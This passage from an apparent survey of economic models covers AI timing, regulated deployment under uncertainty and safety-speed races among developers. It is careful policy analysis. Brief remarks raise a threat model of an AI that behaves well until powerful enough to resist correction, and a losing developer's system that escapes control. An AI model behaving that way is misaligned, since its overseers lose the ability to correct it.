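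The usual case for giving alignment research more time has the same structure, as do Binder's and Bostrom's basic timing models, in which the launch risk falls as time passes, regardless of how far AI has advanced. If researchers could learn about safety only by building stronger systems, they would learn nothing from extra time at the same level of capability, and the delay would only prolong the state risk. The truth is probably in between, because researchers need time to think and run experiments, but they also learn from better models, and AI agents now do some of the research.

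Readers of the first draft gave two reasons to think that time matters more for safety than for capability. They cited Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Another commenter replied that safety depends on the effort put into it, and that a poor and reckless society could waste any extra time. This is a good objection to slowing the whole economy, but a much weaker one to slowing only AI, which would leave most of society's wealth available for safety research.

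### Speeding up some technologies and delaying others

The case for acceleration covers only a balanced speed-up, in which dangerous and protective technologies advance together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it may be better to promote vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens. In the earlier example, protective technology that halved the hazard during the 40 dangerous years would lower the cumulative hazard from 0.42 to 0.22. Doubling the speed of everything would lower it only slightly more, and would make the danger arrive sooner. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, one commenter similarly says that people worried about existential risk mostly try to shift resources towards safety and seldom try to slow growth.

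Speeding up AI alone is not a balanced acceleration either. An AI boom that outruns its safeguards looks much more like the counterexample than the main model. *AI acceleration*, a Faster, please! newsletter article about the 2024 version, ends by suggesting that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all", which the paper doesn't support.

In 2022, McAleese had already compared the risks of delaying AI alone. McAleese guessed that superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. Using estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese put the state risk from nuclear war, climate change and other existing dangers at only about 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added, and even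 a 1,000-year delay would add a state risk of only about 3%.

Other step risks are much larger. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other dangers from future technology add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity through those dangers, so McAleese considers whether humanity should build it first. But doing so leaves less time for alignment research. McAleese concludes that delay tends to help if AI risk is high relative to the other risks, and tends to hurt if it is low.

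But the decision depends on how much each risk changes in a year. Spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08% a year. A year of delay would remove about twelve times as much risk as it added, although the two totals are nearly the same. Hurrying would be justified only if alignment research were far less productive than McAleese guessed, or if some other dangerous technology were close to being developed.

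With McAleese's figures for AI, the planner in Bostrom's basic model would still launch immediately, because it also takes into account the ordinary deaths of people alive today.

McAleese favors slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls differential technological development. The aim is to avoid having to choose between rushing AI and facing other new technologies without it. For example, slowing synthetic biology along with AI would give alignment researchers more time without exposing humanity to new pathogens in the meantime. This approach would require extensive international coordination, and McAleese warns that war or worsening relations between the great powers could make that much harder.

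If computer chips keep getting cheaper while AI development waits, more groups will eventually be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including small ones with no safety team. McAleese therefore suggests slowing chip progress too, but expects chipmakers to have strong incentives to resist, and thinks restricting large amounts of computing power to trustworthy organizations is more feasible.

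## How fast to deploy AI while its harms are still being learned

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner knows how dangerous each level of technology is. In practice, schools, banks and social media companies are adopting AI before anyone knows how much harm it will do there. The choice variable in this section is how far and how fast to deploy AI. Society would survive most of the harms, such as disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. In this section, a "disaster" means that the technology turns out to be harmful, while a "catastrophe" still means human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

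### What waiting is worth

Suppose an AI system brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it also does damage worth 4 in each period, for a net loss of 3 per period. Results in the second period count for 0.9 as much as results in the first. On average, the system is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per period, so it looks worth adopting.

If adoption is irreversible, adopting now is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38. If the planner will learn after the first period whether the system is safe, even without adopting it, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72, because the planner will then adopt only a safe system. Waiting gives up 0.2 in the first period but avoids the risk of being stuck with a harmful system.

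Waiting is better here only because adoption is irreversible and waiting reveals whether the system is harmful. If the planner could drop a harmful system after one period, adopting now would be worth 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92, more than waiting. If waiting revealed nothing, it would be worth 0.18, less than adopting now. Waiting for an imperfect test is still better than adopting now if the test would catch a harmful system more than 37% of the time.

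### Learning as time passes

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster occurs, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

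Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the paper's example, the probability that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to 13% after ten years without a disaster and 8% after twenty. It falls at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology.

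Let Q₀ and Q₁ be a sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, and g₀ and g₁ the rates at which they grow. The sector should switch when

Q₁ − Q₀ > µλη × [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (d − 1)Q₁/(ρ − g₁)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, µ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike (5%), and η is the chance that the sector would be stuck (one half). The bracket is the present value, at discount rate ρ, of what a stuck sector loses. The sector loses the old technology's output and suffers damage of d times its new output, partly offset by the new output itself.

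Suppose the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. After 20 quiet years, the new one produces 13% more than the old one. In a sector where the damage would equal output, the expected loss from getting stuck is 11% of the old technology's annual output, so the sector should switch. Where the damage would be three times output, the expected loss is 44%, and the sector should wait until year 35.

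Each sector switches to AI all at once. Adoption across the economy is gradual only because the potential losses are larger in some sectors than in others. If all sectors were alike, the whole economy should switch at the same time.

The most surprising result is about technologies that improve faster. The first two rows of the table use Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, with damage between one and five times output. The last two rows change only the discount rate.

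| Discount rate | Growth of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.6% | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 4% | 3.8% | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |
| 6% | 2.6% | Year 12 | Year 25 | Year 31 |
| 6% | 3.8% | Year 5 | Year 17 | Year 24 |

With a 4% discount rate, the better technology starts sooner but takes much longer to spread. Damage grows with capability, so a sector stuck with the technology is harmed more each year. A stream of damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6%, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. A short delay sacrifices little by comparison, because most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

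That sevenfold jump happens because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 6%, the better technology should spread faster throughout. The formula also fails if growth exceeds the discount rate, so it applies to the 10% growth in Jones's examples only if the discount rate is above 10%.

The result also depends on the damage being large and growing with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement calls for faster adoption if the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. Their *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that the same is true if the damage is a fixed amount. They argue that many of the feared harms of AI grow with capability. This is plausible for cyberattacks and disinformation, but less obviously so for harms such as students no longer writing their own essays.

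### Which sectors should go first

Companies that bear only part of the damage from AI adopt it too early, and may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The platforms would then be among the first to adopt AI, even though they should be among the last.

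A separate tax for each sector would solve both problems if it equaled the expected damage that companies in that sector ignore. A single tax on all AI use slows every sector down but doesn't change the order in which they adopt it, because companies with little to lose still go first. When regulators cannot set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring AI from the most harmful sectors until a set date and letting the others choose freely. They prove that some rule of this kind is always better than no regulation, and that combining it with a tax generally works even better. The regulator has to know roughly which uses are the most dangerous. The European Union's AI Act already depends on such knowledge, because it singles out "high-risk" uses.

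### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the disaster even if no sector uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan of earlier sections) calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many harms of AI. Researchers in a laboratory can see what a chatbot does to one student's essay, but they can't easily see what happens to education once every student and teacher has a chatbot.

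In Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024, published in 2025), the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI. If half the economy uses a harmful system, the harm has a 50% chance of being discovered in that period. The next table applies this to the two-period example and shows how much of the economy should adopt AI immediately. It includes a more pessimistic planner, who puts the chance of harm at 28% and would never adopt AI without new information, because AI's average value is then slightly negative.

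| How the planner learns | 20% chance of harm | 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 0% |
| Lab finds half of harmful systems, adoption reversible | 100% | 0% |
| Lab finds half of harmful systems, adoption irreversible | 0% | 0% |
| Only use reveals harm, adoption reversible | 100% | 100% |
| Only use reveals harm, adoption irreversible | 69% | 42% |

When adoption is irreversible and a lab can find half of the harmful systems, both planners should wait. If only use reveals the harm, both should start immediately, even though neither can turn back. The assumption that reverses the advice is therefore about where the information comes from. With irreversible adoption, the best share to adopt at once is

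½ + (b − µd)/(2δµ(d − b)),

where b is the benefit, d the damage, µ the chance of harm and δ the weight on the second period. An optimist, for whom b exceeds µd, adopts more than half, and a pessimist adopts less. (The 2024 draft has algebra slips in this formula and in the one for reversible adoption. The figures here use corrected versions.)

The pessimist gains only about 0.03 from adopting 42%, compared with zero for never adopting. If adoption is reversible, the same planner gains 0.53 from trying AI everywhere for one period. The case for learning by use is therefore strong when people can withdraw a system and weak when they can't. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's lay summary of Gans's article, similarly says that if a rollout is irreversible, it would be good to find more reliable ways of learning in the lab.

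The 69% figure also depends on the assumption that discovery is proportional to use. The first million users probably reveal far more than the last million. Suppose a trial covering a tenth of the economy would expose a harmful system nine times out of ten. For the planner with a 20% chance of harm, that trial is worth 0.64, compared with 0.43 for the 69% rollout. This supports small trials rather than rapid adoption. In a newspaper column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommends more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage.

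Everyone would like someone else to run small trials. Gans notes that countries can learn from one another's adoption, and that people usually produce too little information when others can use it for free. He also finds that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it, because a government that has already invested in cybersecurity or in support for people who lose their jobs gains less from discovering early that AI is harmful.

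### A speed limit for developers who know more

In Gans's model, a single planner learns everything there is to know. But AI companies know more about their systems than regulators do, and may be willing to take more risk. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer that learns privately in two ways, by scaling the technology up, which is irreversible, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator sees only part of what the developer learns, and does not know how the developer learns or exactly how much risk it will accept.

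They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the level of the technology, such as its number of users or the computing power behind it. The developer can scale up to the cap without paying anything but may not exceed it. The cap never falls, since scaling up is irreversible, but it rises faster or slower depending on what the regulator has learned. The best cap at each date is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Unlike a speed limit on a road, the cap lets a developer that has held back for a year catch up at once.

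No rule guarantees a better worst-case outcome than the speed limit. To see why, suppose first that the developer knows nothing that the regulator doesn't. No rule can then do better than the path the regulator would choose for itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that.

If the developer deploys right up to the speed limit, the result is what the regulator would have chosen. A developer that stops short of the limit must have learned something worrying, or expect to learn something important soon. Since the developer accepts more risk than the public does, anything that makes it hold back would also make a fully informed regulator hold back.

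In the earlier example, the public wants to go ahead if the chance of harm is below 25%. Suppose the developer bears only half of the net loss, so it wants to go ahead if the chance is below 40%. If it privately learns that the chance is 50%, it stops, as the public wants. At 30%, it wants to continue, but the cap stops it. At 10%, the cap also stops it, and society loses some benefits. The regulator has to accept this loss because it cannot tell whether the developer has learned that the chance is 10% or 30%.

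The same reasoning explains why the regulator needs no long-term commitment. When a developer stops early, the regulator has no reason to loosen the rules to restart development. When a developer reaches the cap and asks for more, its confidence may be the 30% kind, so the regulator has a reason to refuse. Under other rules with the same guarantee, the regulator pays developers to keep going until they reach the cap. It would later want to cancel those payments, because they encourage developers to ignore bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, of all the rules with the best guarantee over both what developers learn and how much risk they accept, the speed limit is the only one a regulator never has reason to abandon.

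"Never has reason to abandon" means only that no other rule would do at least as well in every possible case and better in some. A regulator who has a firm opinion about which cases are likely, or who is under pressure from industry, could still want to change the rule. The guarantee also fails if developers are more cautious than the public, for example because they fear lawsuits.

The speed limit extends a result from Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which everyone learns only as the technology scales up, not from the passing of time. The best rule in that setting is a cap on quantity that changes with the regulator's information, with no tax below the cap. Once a developer stops scaling up, there is nothing more to learn, so it never resumes. When time also brings information, a developer may stop and later resume, so the newer rule has to set the cap for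 each date. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that the speed limit still works if waiting also gives people time to make the technology safer.

The earlier paper also explains why a tax on AI use can fail without a hard limit. Suppose a tax makes the developer stop exactly where the public wants, given what everyone believes today. Months then pass without a disaster, and the developer becomes confident enough to pay the tax and continue, although the public, with the same information, would still want to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". If the possible harm grows much faster with scale than the possible benefit, the losses have no upper bound. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that companies and regulators always have the same beliefs, so this is a serious problem for their taxes.

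### Sector limits, staged releases and usage caps

| Model | What people learn | How they learn it | Who learns | What it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Whether a disaster is coming | Time passes without one | Everyone equally | Sector limits |
| Gans | Whether AI does more harm than good | People use it, or a lab tests it | A single planner | Staged releases |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) | Whether the technology is beneficial or harmful | The developer scales up or waits | The developer more than the regulator | Usage caps |

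Sector limits make sense when the harm differs a lot between uses and evidence will arrive anyway, for instance from other countries. A hospital regulator could wait for that evidence while software companies deploy AI.

A staged release suits harms that appear only in use, if the developer can withdraw the system. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. They find that this achieves the best outcome for society and that taxes do not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one expects.

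Usage caps are most useful when the developer knows much more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that drug trials already work similarly. A company tests a new drug on more people in each phase and can stop at any time, and the US Food and Drug Administration can refuse to let it start the next phase. British regulators have similarly let financial technology companies try new products within limits on time or the number of customers.

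Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, nobody can limit the model's use or withdraw it. Usage caps and staged releases no longer work, so the developer has to learn about the model's harms before publishing. Competition can also remove the benefit of waiting, since a company that waits may lose its position to a rival.

### When the first serious harm is final

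Society can learn about AI's harms by using it only if it survives those harms. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to 8% if 20 years pass without one. At the start, the chance that the disaster happens during those years is 13%. This risk is tolerable in their model because almost every sector is still using the old technology and escapes the damage. If the disaster were human extinction, and only using AI could show whether it was coming, people would have to accept a 13% risk of extinction to get the same reassurance.

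Going more slowly would not make the reassurance any cheaper. Suppose people learn only from the fact that a catastrophe hasn't happened yet. By Bayes' rule, lowering the probability that a system is deadly from p to q carries a total risk of

(p − q)/(1 − q),

whether it takes one year or a hundred. Going from 20% to 1% carries a risk of 19%, which is nearly the whole danger.

Learning by use can still work if dangerous systems usually cause smaller accidents first. If nine out of ten deadly systems first caused an accident that people survived, and everyone stopped when it happened, the 13% risk would fall to 1.3%. A system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning. How often AI would give one may be the most important unknown in this discussion, and none of the three models includes it.

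The alternative is to learn before deployment, as Bostrom's planner does with safety tests, but this may be hard too. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote a group of computer scientists who expect safety tests of sufficiently capable AI agents to be "either dangerous or uninformative".

Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that a 2023 open letter was premature in calling for a six-month pause on training the largest AI systems, because more powerful systems have since done no significant harm and have taught people a lot. They may be right about those systems. But in their own theory, the absence of harm produces weak optimism, so it is poor evidence about much more capable systems.

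Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should build up their ability to respond before the risks and benefits are unmistakable, because waiting until then will probably be too late. A regulator that plans to tighten a cap when bad news arrives will need inspectors, legal powers and access to the companies' data in place beforehand to act on it.

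## Races in which each developer divides effort between speed and safety

Unless a regulator holds every company to the same limit, such as a cap on the use of AI, a developer that takes more care risks losing to one that takes less. In the models below, each developer decides once, before the race, how to divide its effort between speed and safety. Games in which developers can change speed during the race leave more room for cooperation. A catastrophe here means an AI disaster in which every developer loses everything, as in human extinction.

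### The size of the lead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models build on it.

Each team has a capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

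A team values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe if e is 1.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team stays behind as long as

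(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, that is, s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if the gap Δ is larger than the enmity e.

With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of catastrophe is 80%. If the enmity is instead 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%.

This result is bad even for the winner. In the second case, the second team chooses a safety of 0.2, which makes the two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. If both teams added 0.6 to their safety, the leader would still win, the risk would fall to zero, and the expected payoffs would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the second team. But without a binding agreement, the second team could then lower its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

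### More teams, more enmity and more information

The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams and µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Extra teams therefore make close races more common. The risk also depends on µ. If µ is 2, the largest possible difference in capability is worth twice as much as dropping every precaution.

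Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If no team knows even its own capability, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take bigger risks.

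The table gives the risk of catastrophe from these formulas when µ is 2, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows the race is close has a strong reason to neglect safety, and a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues thought this ignorance was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The assumption fits much less well for companies that publish their scores on the same benchmarks.

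Either of the other two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

Extra teams can also make the race safer, but only under narrow conditions. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

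Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology and starting joint projects. They also suggest that teams merge, and that funders favor lines of research in which a team gains little by skimping on safety.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the tiniest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model, two states race to build a dangerous military technology such as advanced AI. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

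e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is the base of natural logarithms and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

The next table solves both versions for two states that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 1.

| Gap in capability | Risk if the higher score always wins | Risk if m is 5 |
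|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 58% |
| 1 | 0% | 17% |

Luck makes close races safer, because a state can no longer count on winning by cutting corners on safety. But when one state is far behind, luck makes the race more dangerous, because the weaker state takes big risks and sometimes wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is usually larger, so more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous.

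Luck also changes how information affects safety. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little influence on who wins. In less decisive races, public information is therefore safer than private information.

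Their example is the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the first nuclear bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the government to delay until his colleagues had done more calculations. The project went ahead partly because of uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

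It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works. Publishing developers' exact positions could be dangerous if they can reach superintelligence by making present systems larger, but it could help if they need new ideas.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter, since a company that comes second may still run a system powerful enough to escape control. The more the loser's precautions affect the overall risk, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. In the second row of the first table, neither team knows any capabilities and the risk is zero. If overall safety were instead the average of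 the two teams' safety levels, each team would cut its own to 0.5 and the risk would be 50%.

### Racing for a prize of negative value

Teams in these models always want someone to build the AI, since no outcome is worse than a catastrophe and no team can choose a world without AI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for the possibility that everyone would be better off if AGI never arrived. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

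In one model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the total speed and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Each firm expects to gain from AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of firms, but above that number the firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A small example, not taken from the paper, reproduces these results. Each firm spends a share x of its resources on speed, and if it reaches AGI first, the risk of catastrophe is x/2. A firm values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a catastrophe at −1, whoever causes it. Firms discount the future at 5% a year. If they spent everything on speed, AGI would take ten years on average.

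Let p be the risk that each firm chooses, and V the expected value of being in the race. A firm that spends slightly more on speed has a better chance of collecting the winner's expected payoff, 1 − 2p. In exchange it accepts a higher risk, which costs it 2p, and it gives up V by ending the race. The best choice therefore satisfies

1 − 4p = V.

When AGI arrives, a firm has a 1/n chance of winning, but a catastrophe would harm it whether or not it wins, so its expected payoff is [1 − (n + 1)p]/n. With three firms, the probability of catastrophe, p, is 25% and the expected payoff is zero.

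| Firms sharing the pool | Risk of catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Payoff per firm when AGI arrives | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 27 years | 0.63 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 22 years | 0.15 | 22.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 20 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 19 years | −0.12 | 27.2% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 18 years | −0.20 | 28.8% |

With ten firms, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI. But a firm that quit would still face the danger from the other nine and would have no chance of winning, so each may as well compete. Dziuda gives this explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

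In general, the critical number of firms in this example is 2 + W/D, where W is the value of winning and D is the loss from a catastrophe. If firms considered a catastrophe only a quarter as bad as winning is good, the race would become a losing one with more than six firms. The critical number falls as firms fear a catastrophe more, which is consistent with AI executives warning of extinction while continuing to build.

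Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that such a race stops only if developers are privately liable for a catastrophe, and calculates how large that liability would have to be. It has to fall on the developer that causes the catastrophe, because a loss that every firm suffers equally gives none of them a reason to drop out. Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, so a government would have to charge developers beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance.

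Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size. This matters for policy because doubling every firm's resources lowers the risk when there are two firms and raises it when there are ten (last column of the table).

The reason is that a firm speeds up to win now instead of staying in the race, and the value of staying, V, depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, V is positive and extra resources increase it by bringing AGI closer, so each firm can be more careful. When there are many, V is negative and richer rivals bring the expected loss closer, which gives each firm more reason to try to win first.

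### Mergers, limits, promises and a public project

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, limits on resources, commitments and a cautious public developer can each make society better off in some environments. In the example, merging ten firms into two without changing the pool lowers the risk from 27.7% to 23.2%.

Limiting resources such as computing power is a less reliable way to reduce risk. If a government halves every firm's resources, the risk falls from 27.7% to 26.7% with ten firms, but rises from 23.2% to 23.9% with two. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. These changes in risk are small and come from made-up numbers, but halving resources also roughly doubles the wait. If outside researchers made good use of the extra years,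 as they do in Bostrom's timing model, a limit could be worthwhile even with two firms.

A firm that can credibly commit to caution may also gain from it, according to UChicago Harris, because its rivals should respond by slowing down. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to a risk of 20% instead of 23.2%, the other lowers its own risk to 22.7%. The firm that made the commitment gains less than 1%, while its rival gains 23%. If both commit to 20%, each gains 21%.

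So a firm has little reason to slow down first and a strong reason to want a rule for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies that ask for regulation may just want relief from the pressure to keep up, so their requests need not show public spirit. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported one such request. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, warned in the same month that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The two reports are consistent, since firms in the model want a common rule because they won't slow down without one.

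A public project that puts safety first could reduce the risk of catastrophe by winning the race itself and, UChicago Harris reports, by encouraging private firms to be more careful. The first effect is much larger in an example where the public project has a catastrophe risk of 5% and a 2% chance per year of reaching AGI. When it joins a race between ten private firms, the overall risk falls from about 28% to 21%, although the firms' own risk hardly changes. With two private firms, the overall risk falls from 23% to 18%, even though those firms become slightly less careful. The project also brings AGI several years closer, and it helps only if the government keeps it cautious when private firms seem about to win.

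### Giving away part of the prize

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the *Racing to the Precipice* model and found that it could also make the race safer.

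Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Firms rate donations on the same scale as a rival's success. A donation enmity d of 0 means that giving the money away is as good as keeping it, and a d of 1 means that it is as bad as a catastrophe. Because winners and losers alike get some value from the donations, the clause narrows the difference between winning and losing. Firms then behave as if their enmity were

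e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

and the leader's safety is the gap divided by this smaller number.

In the earlier race with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, if d is 0.4 and firms pledge half the prize, the effective enmity is 0.625 and the risk falls from 80% to 68%. If they pledge 87%, the effective enmity is 0.2 and the risk falls to zero. The larger pledge also raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.65, because a small share of a safe prize is worth more than the whole of a prize the leader will probably never receive.

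Bova and colleagues find that firms are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. Suppose firms decide before they know their capabilities, with µ at 2 and an enmity of 0.5. Two firms would agree to give away the whole prize if d is at most about 0.4. Five firms would agree if d is at most about 0.67, even though they would then rather see a rival win than give the money away. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs it, so no firm puts itself at a disadvantage by signing first.

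Firms rarely prefer to have no clause once they learn their capabilities, which Bova and colleagues take as evidence that the pledge is credible. This shows that firms would seldom abandon the pledge during the race, but the temptation is greater afterwards, when a winner whose AI works would gain by keeping everything. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe also has no selfish reason to sign.

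The model also assumes that firms can divide the prize like money. That is reasonable for profits, but much less so when a government fears a rival's military power or a founder believes that only one company can be trusted with superintelligence.

Still, shrinking the prize may work better than reducing the number of competitors. In the ten-firm example, a pledge to give away half the prize lowers the risk from 28% to 19%, even if a firm cares no more about the donations than about a rival's safe win. Merging the ten firms into two lowers it only to 23%.

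### Conflicting advice

The models disagree most sharply about slowing the leader. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a large lead allows the leader to be careful. If a limit on computing power narrows the gap from 0.5 to 0.2 at an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 60%. A limit that shrinks every team's capability also raises the risk, because skipping precautions then matters more relative to skill. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and an enmity of 1, lowering µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42% to 67%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for crowded races, where firms with fewer resources expect the bad outcome to come later and have less reason to rush.

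A large lead can also be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same model implies that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous if enmity is high. A government that wants to protect a leader's advantage therefore has to ask whether the country or company behind would give up or take more risks.

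Researchers also disagree about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest keeping capabilities private when enmity is high or capability matters a lot, while Emery-Xu and colleagues favor openness unless the race is highly decisive. When developers hide their capabilities from each other, they can't easily check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. An inspector could avoid part of this problem by confirming that each developer meets a safety standard without revealing how far ahead anyone is.

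Nearly all the models imply that fewer competitors would be better, but they leave out the main objection, which is that power would be concentrated. In these models, a merged developer that wins safely is a complete success, whatever it then does with its power. Citizens who fear a single company or government controlling superintelligence might reasonably accept a few more percentage points of risk to avoid it.

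## Races in which developers adjust their speed as they go

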